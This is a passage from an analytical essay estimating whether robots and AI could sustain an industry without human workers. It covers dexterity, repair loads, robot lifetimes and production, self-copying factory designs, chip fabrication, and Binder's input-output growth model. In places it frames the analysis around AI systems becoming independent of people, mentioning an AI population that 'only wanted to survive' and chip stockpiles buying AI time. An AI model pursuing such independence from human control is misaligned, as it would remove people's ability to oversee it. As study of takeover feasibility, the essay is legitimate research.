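Companies hope that robots will learn dexterity from enough examples, as AI systems learned to recognise speech and pictures and to write text. Brooks replies that in those cases engineers already knew how to record the right data. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Figure and Tesla have been training their robots on videos of people's hands, which don't show the forces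 involved. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity won't be used profitably for more than ten years.

He also says that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, which supports Lee. Most factory robots still use two parallel fingers that open and close, or suction cups.

Cotra leans towards the opposite view. Companies already make thousands of humanoids, and she thinks they aren't very useful yet mainly because their control software isn't good enough, as was true of self-driving cars. She is less certain about hands, and would like to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand or whether nobody knows how to build one. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions another reply to Brooks, that a robot could make up for poor touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars use lidar and radar. Some hands also now have many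 touch sensors. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes one from Sharpa, a Singapore company, that is said to have more than 1,000 in each fingertip. Such sensors make it easier to start on Brooks's problem of collecting data to learn from, but they don't solve it.

Binder goes further than Cotra and says that hardware "is not the bottleneck". His main evidence is remote control. People began handling radioactive material with mechanical arms in the late 1940s, and later used such arms to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, its body must be good enough for that work, and it lacks only a controller. He also points to people who have lost a hand and who farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Robots could use tools bolted straight to their arms, and factories could change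 processes designed around human hands. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the technical version of his argument, he writes that advanced AI would straightforwardly solve the problems with dexterity.

The match experiment fits Binder's view better than Brooks suggests, because the woman did eventually light the match. Losing the feeling in her fingertips slowed her down, though she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand and arm. If poor touch only makes robots slower, they could still do each job but would use more energy on it.

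The remote-control evidence doesn't show that such machines can work quickly and cheaply because, as Binder himself notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. People also maintained the machines. A hand with 22 movable joints may not last for years, as a simple split hook can. Binder therefore has a good answer to Brooks about what robots can do, but a much weaker answer to Lee about how long they can keep doing it.

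### How repair work multiplies the fleet

Suppose that every hour a robot works creates a need for m hours of repair by other robots. This m is the maintenance load. The repair robots wear out as well, so their m hours create a need for another m × m hours of repair, and so on. The total fleet needed for each robot doing other work is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

The last column of the table applies this to the 340 watts of electricity per physical worker in Binder's figures, assuming that repair work takes as much power as other work.

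| Maintenance load (m) | Robots needed for each one doing other work | Electricity per worker replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 340 W |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 380 W |
| 0.5 | 2 | 680 W |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3,400 W |
| 1 or more | impossible | – |

At m = 1, the robots would spend all their time repairing one another. As m approaches 1, each increase in m enlarges the fleet by more. Raising m from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about an eighth to the fleet, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the fleet.

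The maintenance load, m, is the hours of work in an average repair divided by the hours a robot works between repairs. Lee gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. If it works 140 hours a week and the repair takes seven, m is only 0.05 and the fleet has to be about 5% larger. If the repair took 70 hours, m would be 0.5 and the fleet would have to be twice as large. Weekly breakdowns would therefore be tolerable if robots were easy to take apart. Time spent waiting for a spare part doesn't count towards m, because nobody is working on the robot, but the owner needs another robot to fill in.

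The fleet must be much larger if robots are slow at repairs. If a skilled person would need 0.2 hours to do the repairs for each hour a robot works, repair robots working at a quarter of that person's pace would need 0.8 hours, so m rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The fleet must then be five times as large as it would be if no repairs were needed, instead of 1.25 times, and larger still if the robots are also slow at their main jobs.

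Correcting mistakes adds to the robots' workload, as repairs do, and a few percentage points of reliability can greatly change how much it adds. Suppose that robots on a line like AgiBot's had Xiaomi's success rates, and that another robot needed two minutes to deal with each failure. For each hour the line ran, this help would take 0.18 hours at the 98% success rate Xiaomi reached in July, and 0.9 hours at the 90.2% it had in March. If the helpers failed just as often, the line would need 1.2 times as many robots at the July rate and about ten times as many at the March rate. This is only an illustration, because the two companies' robots do different tasks.

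### The energy cost of replacing robots

However well its owners maintain it, a robot eventually needs replacing. The power this takes, averaged over time, is:

replacement power = embodied energy ÷ lifetime

No robot maker appears to have published the embodied energy of a humanoid, so any figure is a guess. A middling guess is 30 gigajoules (GJ), or about 8,300 kWh, which is between the 2,000 kWh of the earlier example and the 30,000 kWh estimated from a $30,000 price. The table shows how much the result depends on both numbers.

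| Robot's lifetime | 2,000 kWh to make | 30 GJ (8,300 kWh) to make | 30,000 kWh to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 910 W | 3,800 W | 13,700 W |
| 1 year | 230 W | 950 W | 3,400 W |
| 3 years | 76 W | 320 W | 1,100 W |
| 10 years | 23 W | 95 W | 340 W |

These figures are per robot. A 30 GJ robot that does the work of four people adds about 80 watts per worker replaced if it lasts three years, and about 950 watts if it lasts three months.

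Binder compares humanoids to cars because they use similar parts. A car that covers 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour has run for only 5,000 hours. A robot working 20 hours a day would reach that in about eight months, so car-like durability would be poor for a robot. Industrial robot arms commonly last ten years or more, but they are bolted to the floor and can't fall over.

The total power needed to run, repair and replace robots is the running power plus the replacement power, divided by 1 − m, where m is the maintenance load. The replacement power is divided too because repair robots also need replacing. A machine doing physical work uses about 680 watts of gas per worker. If the 30 GJ is also primary energy, the total for a robot that lasts three years with a maintenance load of 0.1 is about 840 watts, less than the 1,000 watts needed to supply a person's food in a rich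 country. For a robot that lasts three months with a load of 0.5, the total is about 3,300 watts, well above the 2,300 watts of primary energy that the average person uses for everything. Neither total includes making the servers.

Repairing a robot nearly always takes less energy than making a new one. A working robot and its computing use about 2.8 kWh of gas an hour, so one robot could spend nearly 3,000 hours on a repair before it used the 30 GJ needed to make a new robot. Counting the energy used to make spare parts would lower that limit, but it would still be far more time than a repair usually needs.

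A fast-growing industry might still build disposable robots. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, covers why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* explains that today's equipment lasts for decades partly because interest rates are low. When an industry can double within a year or two, resources spent making a machine last 20 years could instead be used to build more machines now. An AI population that only wanted to survive would have more reason to build durable robots.

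### How fast factories could make robots

How long robots last also limits how many can be in use at once, because the size of a steady fleet equals yearly production multiplied by lifetime. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of each type the world makes.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
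|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They consider their humanoid projection much more speculative than their others. Extending the trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids a year, but the trend starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or publicity because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

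Precision reducers are the parts most likely to limit humanoid production. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a compact set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times as many as are made now. That would take every reducer produced, but other industries buy them too, and spare parts for repairs would have to come from the same supply.

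Better hands would worsen the shortage of reducers. Denain and Rivière's robot has fairly simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors and similar moving parts) in each hand. If enough manufacturers copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. The dexterity Brooks asks for might therefore reduce the number of robots factories can make. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need no clean rooms and makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand.

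In China, a company that spared no expense could probably build a new factory in six to nine months. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after work began. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

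Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They found that in earlier surges, such as American tank production in the Second World War and drone production during the war in Ukraine, yearly growth factors typically rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Allowing for factories and reducers, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

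Whether that would be enough depends heavily on how long the robots last. Replacing ten million physical workers would take 2.5 million robots if each did the work of four people. If the robots lasted three years, factories would have to make about 830,000 a year to keep the fleet at that size, which is within the range Denain and Rivière think is clearly achievable. If they lasted three months, factories would have to make 10 million a year, and a maintenance load of 0.5 would double that to 20 million.

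The study assumes that people build and run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the plants, and then 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots doing this work, but they expect robot labour to speed up production once the first few waves of capable robots are in use.

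## Engineering designs for machines that build their own replacements

Since the 1940s a few mathematicians and engineers have tried to design factories that machines could build and run without people. Their designs give some idea of how heavy such a factory would be and how much power it would use. Nearly all the designs either rely on imported computer chips or assume that chips are fairly easy to make.

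### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to copy itself. Self-copying seems paradoxical because the machine has to work from a description of itself. That description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use its description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The machine has a tape that holds the description, a constructor that builds whatever the description specifies, and a copier that duplicates the description. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains how it would work. The constructor moves around in a "sea" of spare parts, checks each part it picks up against the tape, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a second machine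 with a blank tape. The copier then copies the first tape onto the blank one, and the last instruction switches the new machine on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without following the instructions. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

Von Neumann later described a mathematical version on an endless checkerboard, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this board could copy itself, so self-copying machines are logically possible. But the squares use no energy, and his earlier machine is supplied with ready-made parts.

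How much this leaves out depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "copies" itself by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. At the other extreme, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a proposal for a machine on a beach that would make all its parts from air, seawater and sand. An industry without people would have to start from raw materials, like the beach machine, and would also need a power supply.

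### NASA's lunar factory

NASA became interested in self-copying machines because ordinary factories in space seemed far too slow. In 1979 one of its working groups considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne factory that made only solar cells would take 6,000 years, but a factory that first made more factories would take less than 20, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field.

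The following summer, four members of a NASA study group designed such a factory. It would start as a 100-tonne "seed" about 120 metres across. Robots would pave the ground with slabs of melted lunar soil and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would use hydrofluoric acid to separate it into useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts and make electronics, and robots would assemble everything under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make its own weight in new machinery every year.

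The seed would need 1.7 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the power for the first phase of the data centre in Abilene. Running at that level all year, it would use about 15 million kWh, or 150 kWh per kilogram of new machinery. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design, give a range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, or 40 to 1,000 kWh per kilogram. They call their figures for the parts of the factory "only crude estimates".

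The study's two most important numbers, a mass of 100 tonnes and a copying time of one year, were assumptions. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much on the Moon, and partly because some equipment would work badly if it were smaller. It chose one year for similar reasons. The 1.7 megawatts is therefore an estimate of the power a factory would need if it could copy itself that quickly, and the study doesn't show that it could.

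Small differences in growth assumptions also have large effects on predicted output. If each factory spends a year building one complete copy, the number of factories doubles every year. If every new machine starts helping as soon as it is finished, the total grows about 2.7-fold a year. Freitas and Zachary use the faster rate to predict an output of about a million tonnes a year after ten years. Doubling every year, after a first year spent unpacking, gives about 51,000 tonnes.

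The team wanted the factory to make all its own materials, parts and energy, although people on Earth could still supply instructions. NASA never funded the next step, a three-stage demonstration. Robot arms would have assembled a copy of themselves, first from large ready-made sections and then from small components. In the third stage, they would have built the machines that make the components.

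### Why 96% closure isn't enough

Earlier studies of factories in space aimed for 90% to 96% closure. Freitas and Zachary note that engineers sometimes call the imported remainder "vitamin parts", because a factory needs them only in small amounts but can't do without them. These parts include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Suppose that a 100-tonne factory doubles every year with 96% closure, and that the missing 4% includes its processors. The first doubling needs only four tonnes of imports. After ten doublings the factory weighs 102,400 tonnes, and the next doubling needs 4,096 tonnes. If the imports stop, it can still make 96% of each new machine by weight, but it can't finish any of them:

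complete machines = the smallest value, over all kinds of part, of (number in stock ÷ number each machine needs)

Without processors in stock, the machines cannot build any replacements, however many frames and motors they have. They also stop one by one as their own processors fail.

Now suppose the factory can make everything except the processors, which weigh 0.1 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of machinery. Its closure rises to 99.9%, but it still needs outside supplies to finish a machine. However, one tonne of stored processors is enough for 1,000 tonnes of new machinery, whereas one tonne of the original imports was enough for only 25.

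When a factory starts making a part it used to import, it may also need new machines, which have parts of their own. To make its own bearings, for example, it needs a bearing grinder. If every 100 kinds of part require machines with another 80 new kinds, a list that starts at 100 grows to 500 and stops, but if they require 100 or more, it never stops growing. The same calculation applies to robots that repair one another. Freitas and Zachary add that the factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

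Rare elements cause a different problem. Freitas and Zachary calculate how many kilograms of soil a factory has to process for each kilogram of product:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts. If an element makes up 10% of both the product and the soil and the factory extracts half of it, R is 2. If an element makes up 1% of the product but only 0.01% of the soil, R is 200 at the same extraction rate, and the factory must dig up and process 100 times as much soil. The NASA team therefore designed many of the rarer elements out of its factory.

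### Lackner and Wendt's desert machines

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a system for deserts on Earth that would use only the ten most common elements in the soil. *Robot, Build Thyself*, an article by Bass in Discover magazine, describes how the system might cover a former missile range in New Mexico with solar panels. Small robots would run between the panels on a grid of ceramic tracks.

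Some of the robots would scrape up an inch of soil and others would carry it to ovens, where reactions with carbon at up to 2,300 °C would separate the elements. The rest would make and assemble solar panels, tracks and more robots. Freitas and Merkle report that the number of robots would double every three to six months, largely without human help.

The panels would supply all the energy, so the doubling time limits how much energy can go into making the machinery. A square metre of panel averaging 30 watts produces about 65 kWh in three months and 130 kWh in six, or somewhat more if new panels start contributing along the way. That energy would have to be enough to make another square metre of panel, plus its share of the tracks, ovens and robots.

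Using only common elements keeps the amount of soil needed low. But Lackner and Wendt don't say what the robots would be made of or how the system would make its chips or high-temperature sensors. Freitas and Merkle also point out that hydrogen could leak from the ovens and explode. Nobody appears to have built even a small version.

### Metzger's plan for lunar industry

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues describe a plan, dating from 2013, to start with equipment that can't copy itself and improve it over six generations until it no longer needs anything from Earth. They worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, where some of them had built lunar excavators.

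The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate remotely. It draws 64 kilowatts and makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so each kilogram takes 16 kWh, of which the printers use 10 kWh. That total excludes the heat that mirrors would supply to the refinery and chemical plants, and the energy used on Earth to make the electronics.

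Second-generation machines would be worse than first-generation ones and 2.5 times as heavy, because the printers would have only crude alloys to work with. Later generations would make better alloys, plastics and eventually their own electronics. Metzger and colleagues want the third generation to make 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them.

How much rockets would have to deliver depends on how fast the industry grows. With 12 tonnes landed on the Moon, the plan ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoids, while with 41 tonnes it ends with up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 humanoids. When Metzger and colleagues ran their model without any chip-making on the Moon, the mass of imported chips grew exponentially along with the industry. They conclude that the Moon would need its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, within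 a few decades.

The plan depends heavily on how fast the printers work. The main cases assume 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed each generation could take ten years to make the next, although casting parts in moulds would be faster. The plan also assumes, more doubtfully, that after a couple of decades of progress robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The estimates exclude the cost of developing the technology and of paying the remote operators, whose numbers would increase as the industry grew.

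Engineers have tested only the simplest parts of these designs. In 2008 and 2010, NASA and its partners ran chemical plants designed for the Moon on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, to test basic ways of producing oxygen. More recent designs have similar weights. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a lunar design that starts with two robots and 5 to 10 tonnes of equipment. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself.

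### Machines that do part of the job

The self-copying machines that people have built either make parts or assemble them. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, printed the plastic parts for a second RepRap, which printed parts for a third, according to Hackaday's *RepRap universal constructor achieves self replication* (2008). People had to assemble the printers and supply the motors and electronics. Hackaday's *Machines that build other machines* (2016) noted that the project still hadn't produced a machine that could truly build itself, and that buying a printer was usually cheaper.

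*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a prototype, a simple plastic manipulator, that could assemble a duplicate of itself from parts similar to Lego bricks. It couldn't make the parts, and it needed something else to control it.

Industrial companies have gone further, though with people involved. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese factory, planned by Fujitsu Fanuc in 1980, where robots would make other robots and electronic equipment worth about $70 million in the first year, with only 100 supervisory staff. A factory like this buys much of what it uses from other companies, so its closure is far lower than you might expect from its small staff.

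### Feynman's machine shop

A machine shop may come closer to copying itself than any of these, because lathes and milling machines can make parts for more of them. In 1980, NASA consultant William Bradley concluded that skilled people with enough raw materials could use a machine shop to build another, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) proposes replacing human workers with a robot. His design is a metal box one metre across that contains a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and other tools. It weighs 50 kilograms, draws 3 kilowatts and gets its instructions from AI software in a distant data centre. People feed it 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and it turns them into another box.

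Feynman estimates how long a machine shop would take to copy itself from the price of machine tools. He subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, which comes to about a year of work for one machinist. A professional machinist he asked thought this was about right. A robot can work four times as many hours as a person, but he expects it to be half as fast, so a full-size shop would take about 25 weeks to copy itself. He then shrinks everything to one fifth the size. A cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part one fifth as long in one fifth of the time, so copying takes five weeks.

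The smaller shop weighs 125 times less, but it multiplies faster, so the small shops soon outweigh the large ones. Feynman calculates that after a year there would be about 1,000 small shops weighing 50 tonnes in total, compared with four large ones weighing 25 tonnes in total. After three years there would be a billion small shops. At 3 kilowatts each, they would draw 3,000 gigawatts, nearly as much as the world's average electricity consumption today.

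Steel would make up 92% of the supplies by weight, and lubricant and cutting fluid another 6%. The last 2% would include copper wire, grinding powder and all the electronics. Feynman scaled these shares from the whole US economy, and commenters on his post objected that this understates the problem. Most of the effort goes into making the last 2%, and the United States imports many of its most advanced chips.

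Nobody has tested the design because nobody has software that can do a machinist's job. Feynman thinks AI below human level could run something like it, but a comment under his post calls the plan infeasible unless the AI is near or above human-level general intelligence. One commenter had worked for a company that spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to replace worn cutting edges once or twice a shift and sometimes had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. A bit of dirt could throw off the measurement of a good part, and the machine's correction would then ruin the next one or two parts.

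Feynman thinks robot arms could learn to handle such problems, and that each shop could share its solutions with every other shop. But if the number of shops doubles every five weeks, the human help each one needs must fall just as fast. He calls this "a hope and only a hope". The humanoid robots in recent factory trials have sorted parcels and loaded sheet metal, which is far easier than running a lathe.

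The table compares the electricity that three of the designs would use.

| Design | Starting mass | Power | Time per copy | Electricity per kg of new machinery | Supplies from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1.7 MW | 1 year | 150 kWh | None planned except instructions |
| Metzger and colleagues' first set | 7.7 tonnes | 64 kW | Can't fully copy itself | 16 kWh | Electronics, robots |
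| Feynman's machine shop | 50 kg | 3 kW | 5 weeks | 50 kWh | Steel, electronics, computing |

At these rates, making a 60-kilogram humanoid would take about 1,000 to 9,000 kWh. That mostly falls within the range of 2,000 to 30,000 kWh used above for a robot's embodied energy. The overlap is weak support for that range, because the design figures are also estimates and the lower ones leave out imported parts.

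### From quartz to a finished processor

Chips are the hardest parts for any of these systems to make. The raw material, quartz, is common, although some steps need quartz from unusually pure deposits. An electric furnace heats quartz with carbon to about 2,000 °C and produces silicon that is roughly 99% pure. A chemical plant turns the silicon into a gas, distils it and turns it back into a solid with less than one impurity atom in a billion. Another plant melts the purified silicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pulls out a single large crystal, which saws cut into wafers.

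In the fab, machines coat the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, and other machines etch the pattern into the film, add small amounts of other elements and polish the surface. An advanced wafer goes through a thousand or more steps like these over about three months. Other factories then cut it into chips, test them and package them with memory.

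An advanced chip fab uses very roughly 2,000 kWh of electricity per wafer. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so that is about 15,000 kWh per kilogram, 100 times the average for NASA's lunar factory. But machines contain very little silicon. If chips made up a thousandth of a factory's weight, making them would add only about 15 kWh per kilogram of machinery.

Making AI chips also takes little energy compared with running them. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. If half of them work, each working processor takes about 65 kWh to make, which an H100 uses in four days. Memory, packaging and silicon purification add to the total, but energy is not what makes chips so hard to produce.

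The difficulty lies in the equipment. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light. The German companies Trumpf and Zeiss make the laser and the mirrors, respectively, and thousands of other suppliers provide parts. Those suppliers buy special glass, pure gases and precision tools from other companies. Many of the machines in this supply chain also contain chips, so a fab can't start up without chips made elsewhere.

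NASA's team estimated that its chip plant would weigh 7 tonnes and draw 20 kilowatts. One extreme ultraviolet lithography machine weighs at least 150 tonnes, more than the team's whole factory, and draws about a megawatt. The estimate may have been right for 1980, when a good processor had tens of thousands of transistors, but an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion.

### Stockpiles, older chips and simpler designs

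Chips are small and light, so one option is to stockpile large numbers of them. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a stockpile could keep an AI population of constant size running for years, but it couldn't support a growing one for long. Ten spares for each chip in use would allow only about three and a half doublings, even if no chips failed. A stockpile therefore couldn't make AI systems self-sufficient, but it could give them time to learn how to make more chips.

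Another option is to make older chips, which are easier to manufacture but use more power. Chips from ten years ago didn't need extreme ultraviolet light, although the lithography machines that made them were still very complicated. If the 40% yearly improvement in efficiency that Epoch AI found also held in earlier years, ten-year-old chips would need 29 times as much power for the same computing, raising the 91 watts for one worker-equivalent to 2,600 watts. Twenty-year-old chips would need about 840 times as much, or 76,000 watts. These figures are probably too high, since some of the improvement came from better chip designs that an old fab could also use. Chips from the 1980s would be easier still to make, but one of Feynman's commenters notes that even those took a couple of dozen exotic and very pure materials.

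A small industry could also use slower ways of making chips. Electron beams can draw circuits directly onto silicon without a lithography machine, but this is far too slow for mass production. A factory with simpler controls could manage with fewer chips. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors than those from Earth but to be good enough for lunar machinery.

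That reply works better for a lunar factory than for self-sufficient AI. A factory needs chips to control its machines, and simple ones may be enough. AI systems run on chips, so an industry that can't make powerful chips in large numbers can't support many AI systems, however well it makes everything else.

AI systems on Earth could start with existing fabs, mines and power plants rather than a 100-tonne seed, if there were enough robots to operate those facilities. The world's industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how much smaller a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be, and none of the later designs has settled the question.

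## Economic models of an industry without workers

Economists can start with a whole country, which already makes most of its own machines, instead of the small self-copying factory in the engineers' designs. They can then calculate how fast the country's economy could grow if machines also did the work of its employees. The most detailed calculation is in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the source of the 1-kilowatt robot and 12-kilowatt server used above. He finds that an American economy run by robots could double in size about every 1.2 years without any new technology beyond the robots and AI themselves.

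### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses every five years and then takes years to assemble the results, so its latest detailed tables describe 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

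An imaginary economy with only two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such tables. One makes steel and the other makes machines. All the steel goes into machines, and both industries need machines to operate.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Steel industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | $0 | $0.50 |
| Machines owned | $2 | $1 |
| Machines that wear out each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |

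To make $100 of machines a year, the machine factories need $100 of machines of their own and $50 of steel. The steel mills need another $100 of machines to make that steel. The economy therefore owns $200 of machines and makes $100 of new ones a year. Of these, $20 replace machines that have worn out and $80 are additions, so the stock grows by 40% a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the doubling time is:

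0.693 ÷ growth rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.4 = 1.7 years

The economy can't grow faster than 40% a year by dividing its machines differently. If the mills had $150 of them and the factories only $50, the mills could make more steel than the factories could use. The factories would make $50 of machines a year, $20 of which would replace worn-out ones, so the economy would grow by 15%. The 40% is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests everything. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries.

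For each good, the output has to cover three uses:

yearly output = amount used up in making other goods + replacements + (growth rate × amount that industries own)

The von Neumann rate is the highest growth rate at which this holds for every good at once. Households and foreign buyers get nothing.

### How Binder arrives at 1.2 years

Binder applies this rule to 398 American industries. He adds the roads, water systems and public power companies that private firms depend on, which brings the total value of equipment and structures to about $34 trillion. If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years.

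Real economies grow by only a few per cent a year because they can't manufacture workers. Extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

Binder then models factories running for longer. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, working around the clock but still stopping for maintenance and tool changes. At these hours, the growth rate rises to 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would be 1.38, which Binder considers a theoretical maximum.

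He then includes the cost of replacing workers by adding two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every other industry has to own enough robots to replace its physical workers and buy enough computing to replace all of its workers. This lowers the rate only slightly, to 0.79. Robots make up 1.4% of the growing economy's output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third.

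To allow for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, he doubles the equipment that mines and wells need, and the rate falls to 0.70.

The last step adds delays. A factory that takes a year to build ties up its materials for about six months on average, because some are installed at the start and some at the end. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, the same resources could have grown by 35% in those six months if put to use immediately, so the delay has the same effect as the factory needing 35% more resources. With an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment, the growth rate falls to 0.59 a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years.

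| What the calculation includes | Growth rate and doubling time, present hours | Growth rate and doubling time, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing as well | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Dearer mining and fuel as well | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Construction delays as well | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
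| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The last row uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to consume. That formula doesn't apply to Cotra's thought experiment, where nobody is left to consume anything.

Binder also tries a case where robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. At emergency hours, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before any allowance for mining or delays. His table thus shows growth slowing by about 40%, although he writes in his article for AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly.

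Binder's tables stop at ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, although the top of Carlsmith's main range is 100 times that estimate. By Binder's figures, renting enough computing to replace one worker costs about $1,100 a year at the central estimate and would cost about $108,000 at 100 times the computing, which is more than the $70,000 a year he assumes a worker costs. Binder has acknowledged that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a great deal, but he expects computing to become cheap enough that the slowdown wouldn't last long.

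Results are similar for other rich countries. Using coarser tables and assuming labour is free, he gets growth rates between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. He sets aside higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems with the data.

The series appeared online without peer review, and Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance. After publication, he revised the first part to make its robot and computing costs more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The first two steps are based mostly on government statistics, but the robot costs and the length of construction delays are his own assumptions.

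### What the calculation assumes about maintenance

Binder takes his rates of wear from US government estimates, which are based on the age at which owners retire their equipment. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and structures lose 2% to 4%. People maintained that equipment throughout its life, so using the same rates for an industry without people assumes that robots would maintain its equipment equally well.

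The model includes repair work, since mechanics are among the workers the robots replace and repair firms are among the industries in the tables. But it assumes that robots can do every repair job, which the trials in data centres are far from showing, and that an hour of a robot's work is equivalent to an hour of a person's.

In the model, slow or fragile robots would have much the same effect as expensive ones. A maintenance load of 0.9, which multiplies the robots and computing needed by ten, roughly matches Binder's tenfold case, in which the economy still doubles in 1.5 years. At a load of 1, the economy couldn't grow. The growth rate is therefore fairly insensitive to how well robots are made, but it collapses once they can barely keep themselves running.

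The calculation also assumes that equipment wears out with age, regardless of use. If it wore out in proportion to use, running factories for longer would raise growth less. Binder calculates that the growth rate with free labour would then fall from 0.85 to about 0.83 at emergency hours, and from 1.38 to about 1.29 at 168 hours a week. Pipelines and buildings mostly decay with time, while machines with moving parts wear out with use, so the true figures are probably in between. This error may be partly offset because the calculation also counts equipment that owners retire when something better comes along, which wouldn't happen in an economy with no new technology.

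### What the industry could do without

The 2017 tables describe factories designed for people. In the third part of the series, Binder removes from them what would serve no purpose without human workers.

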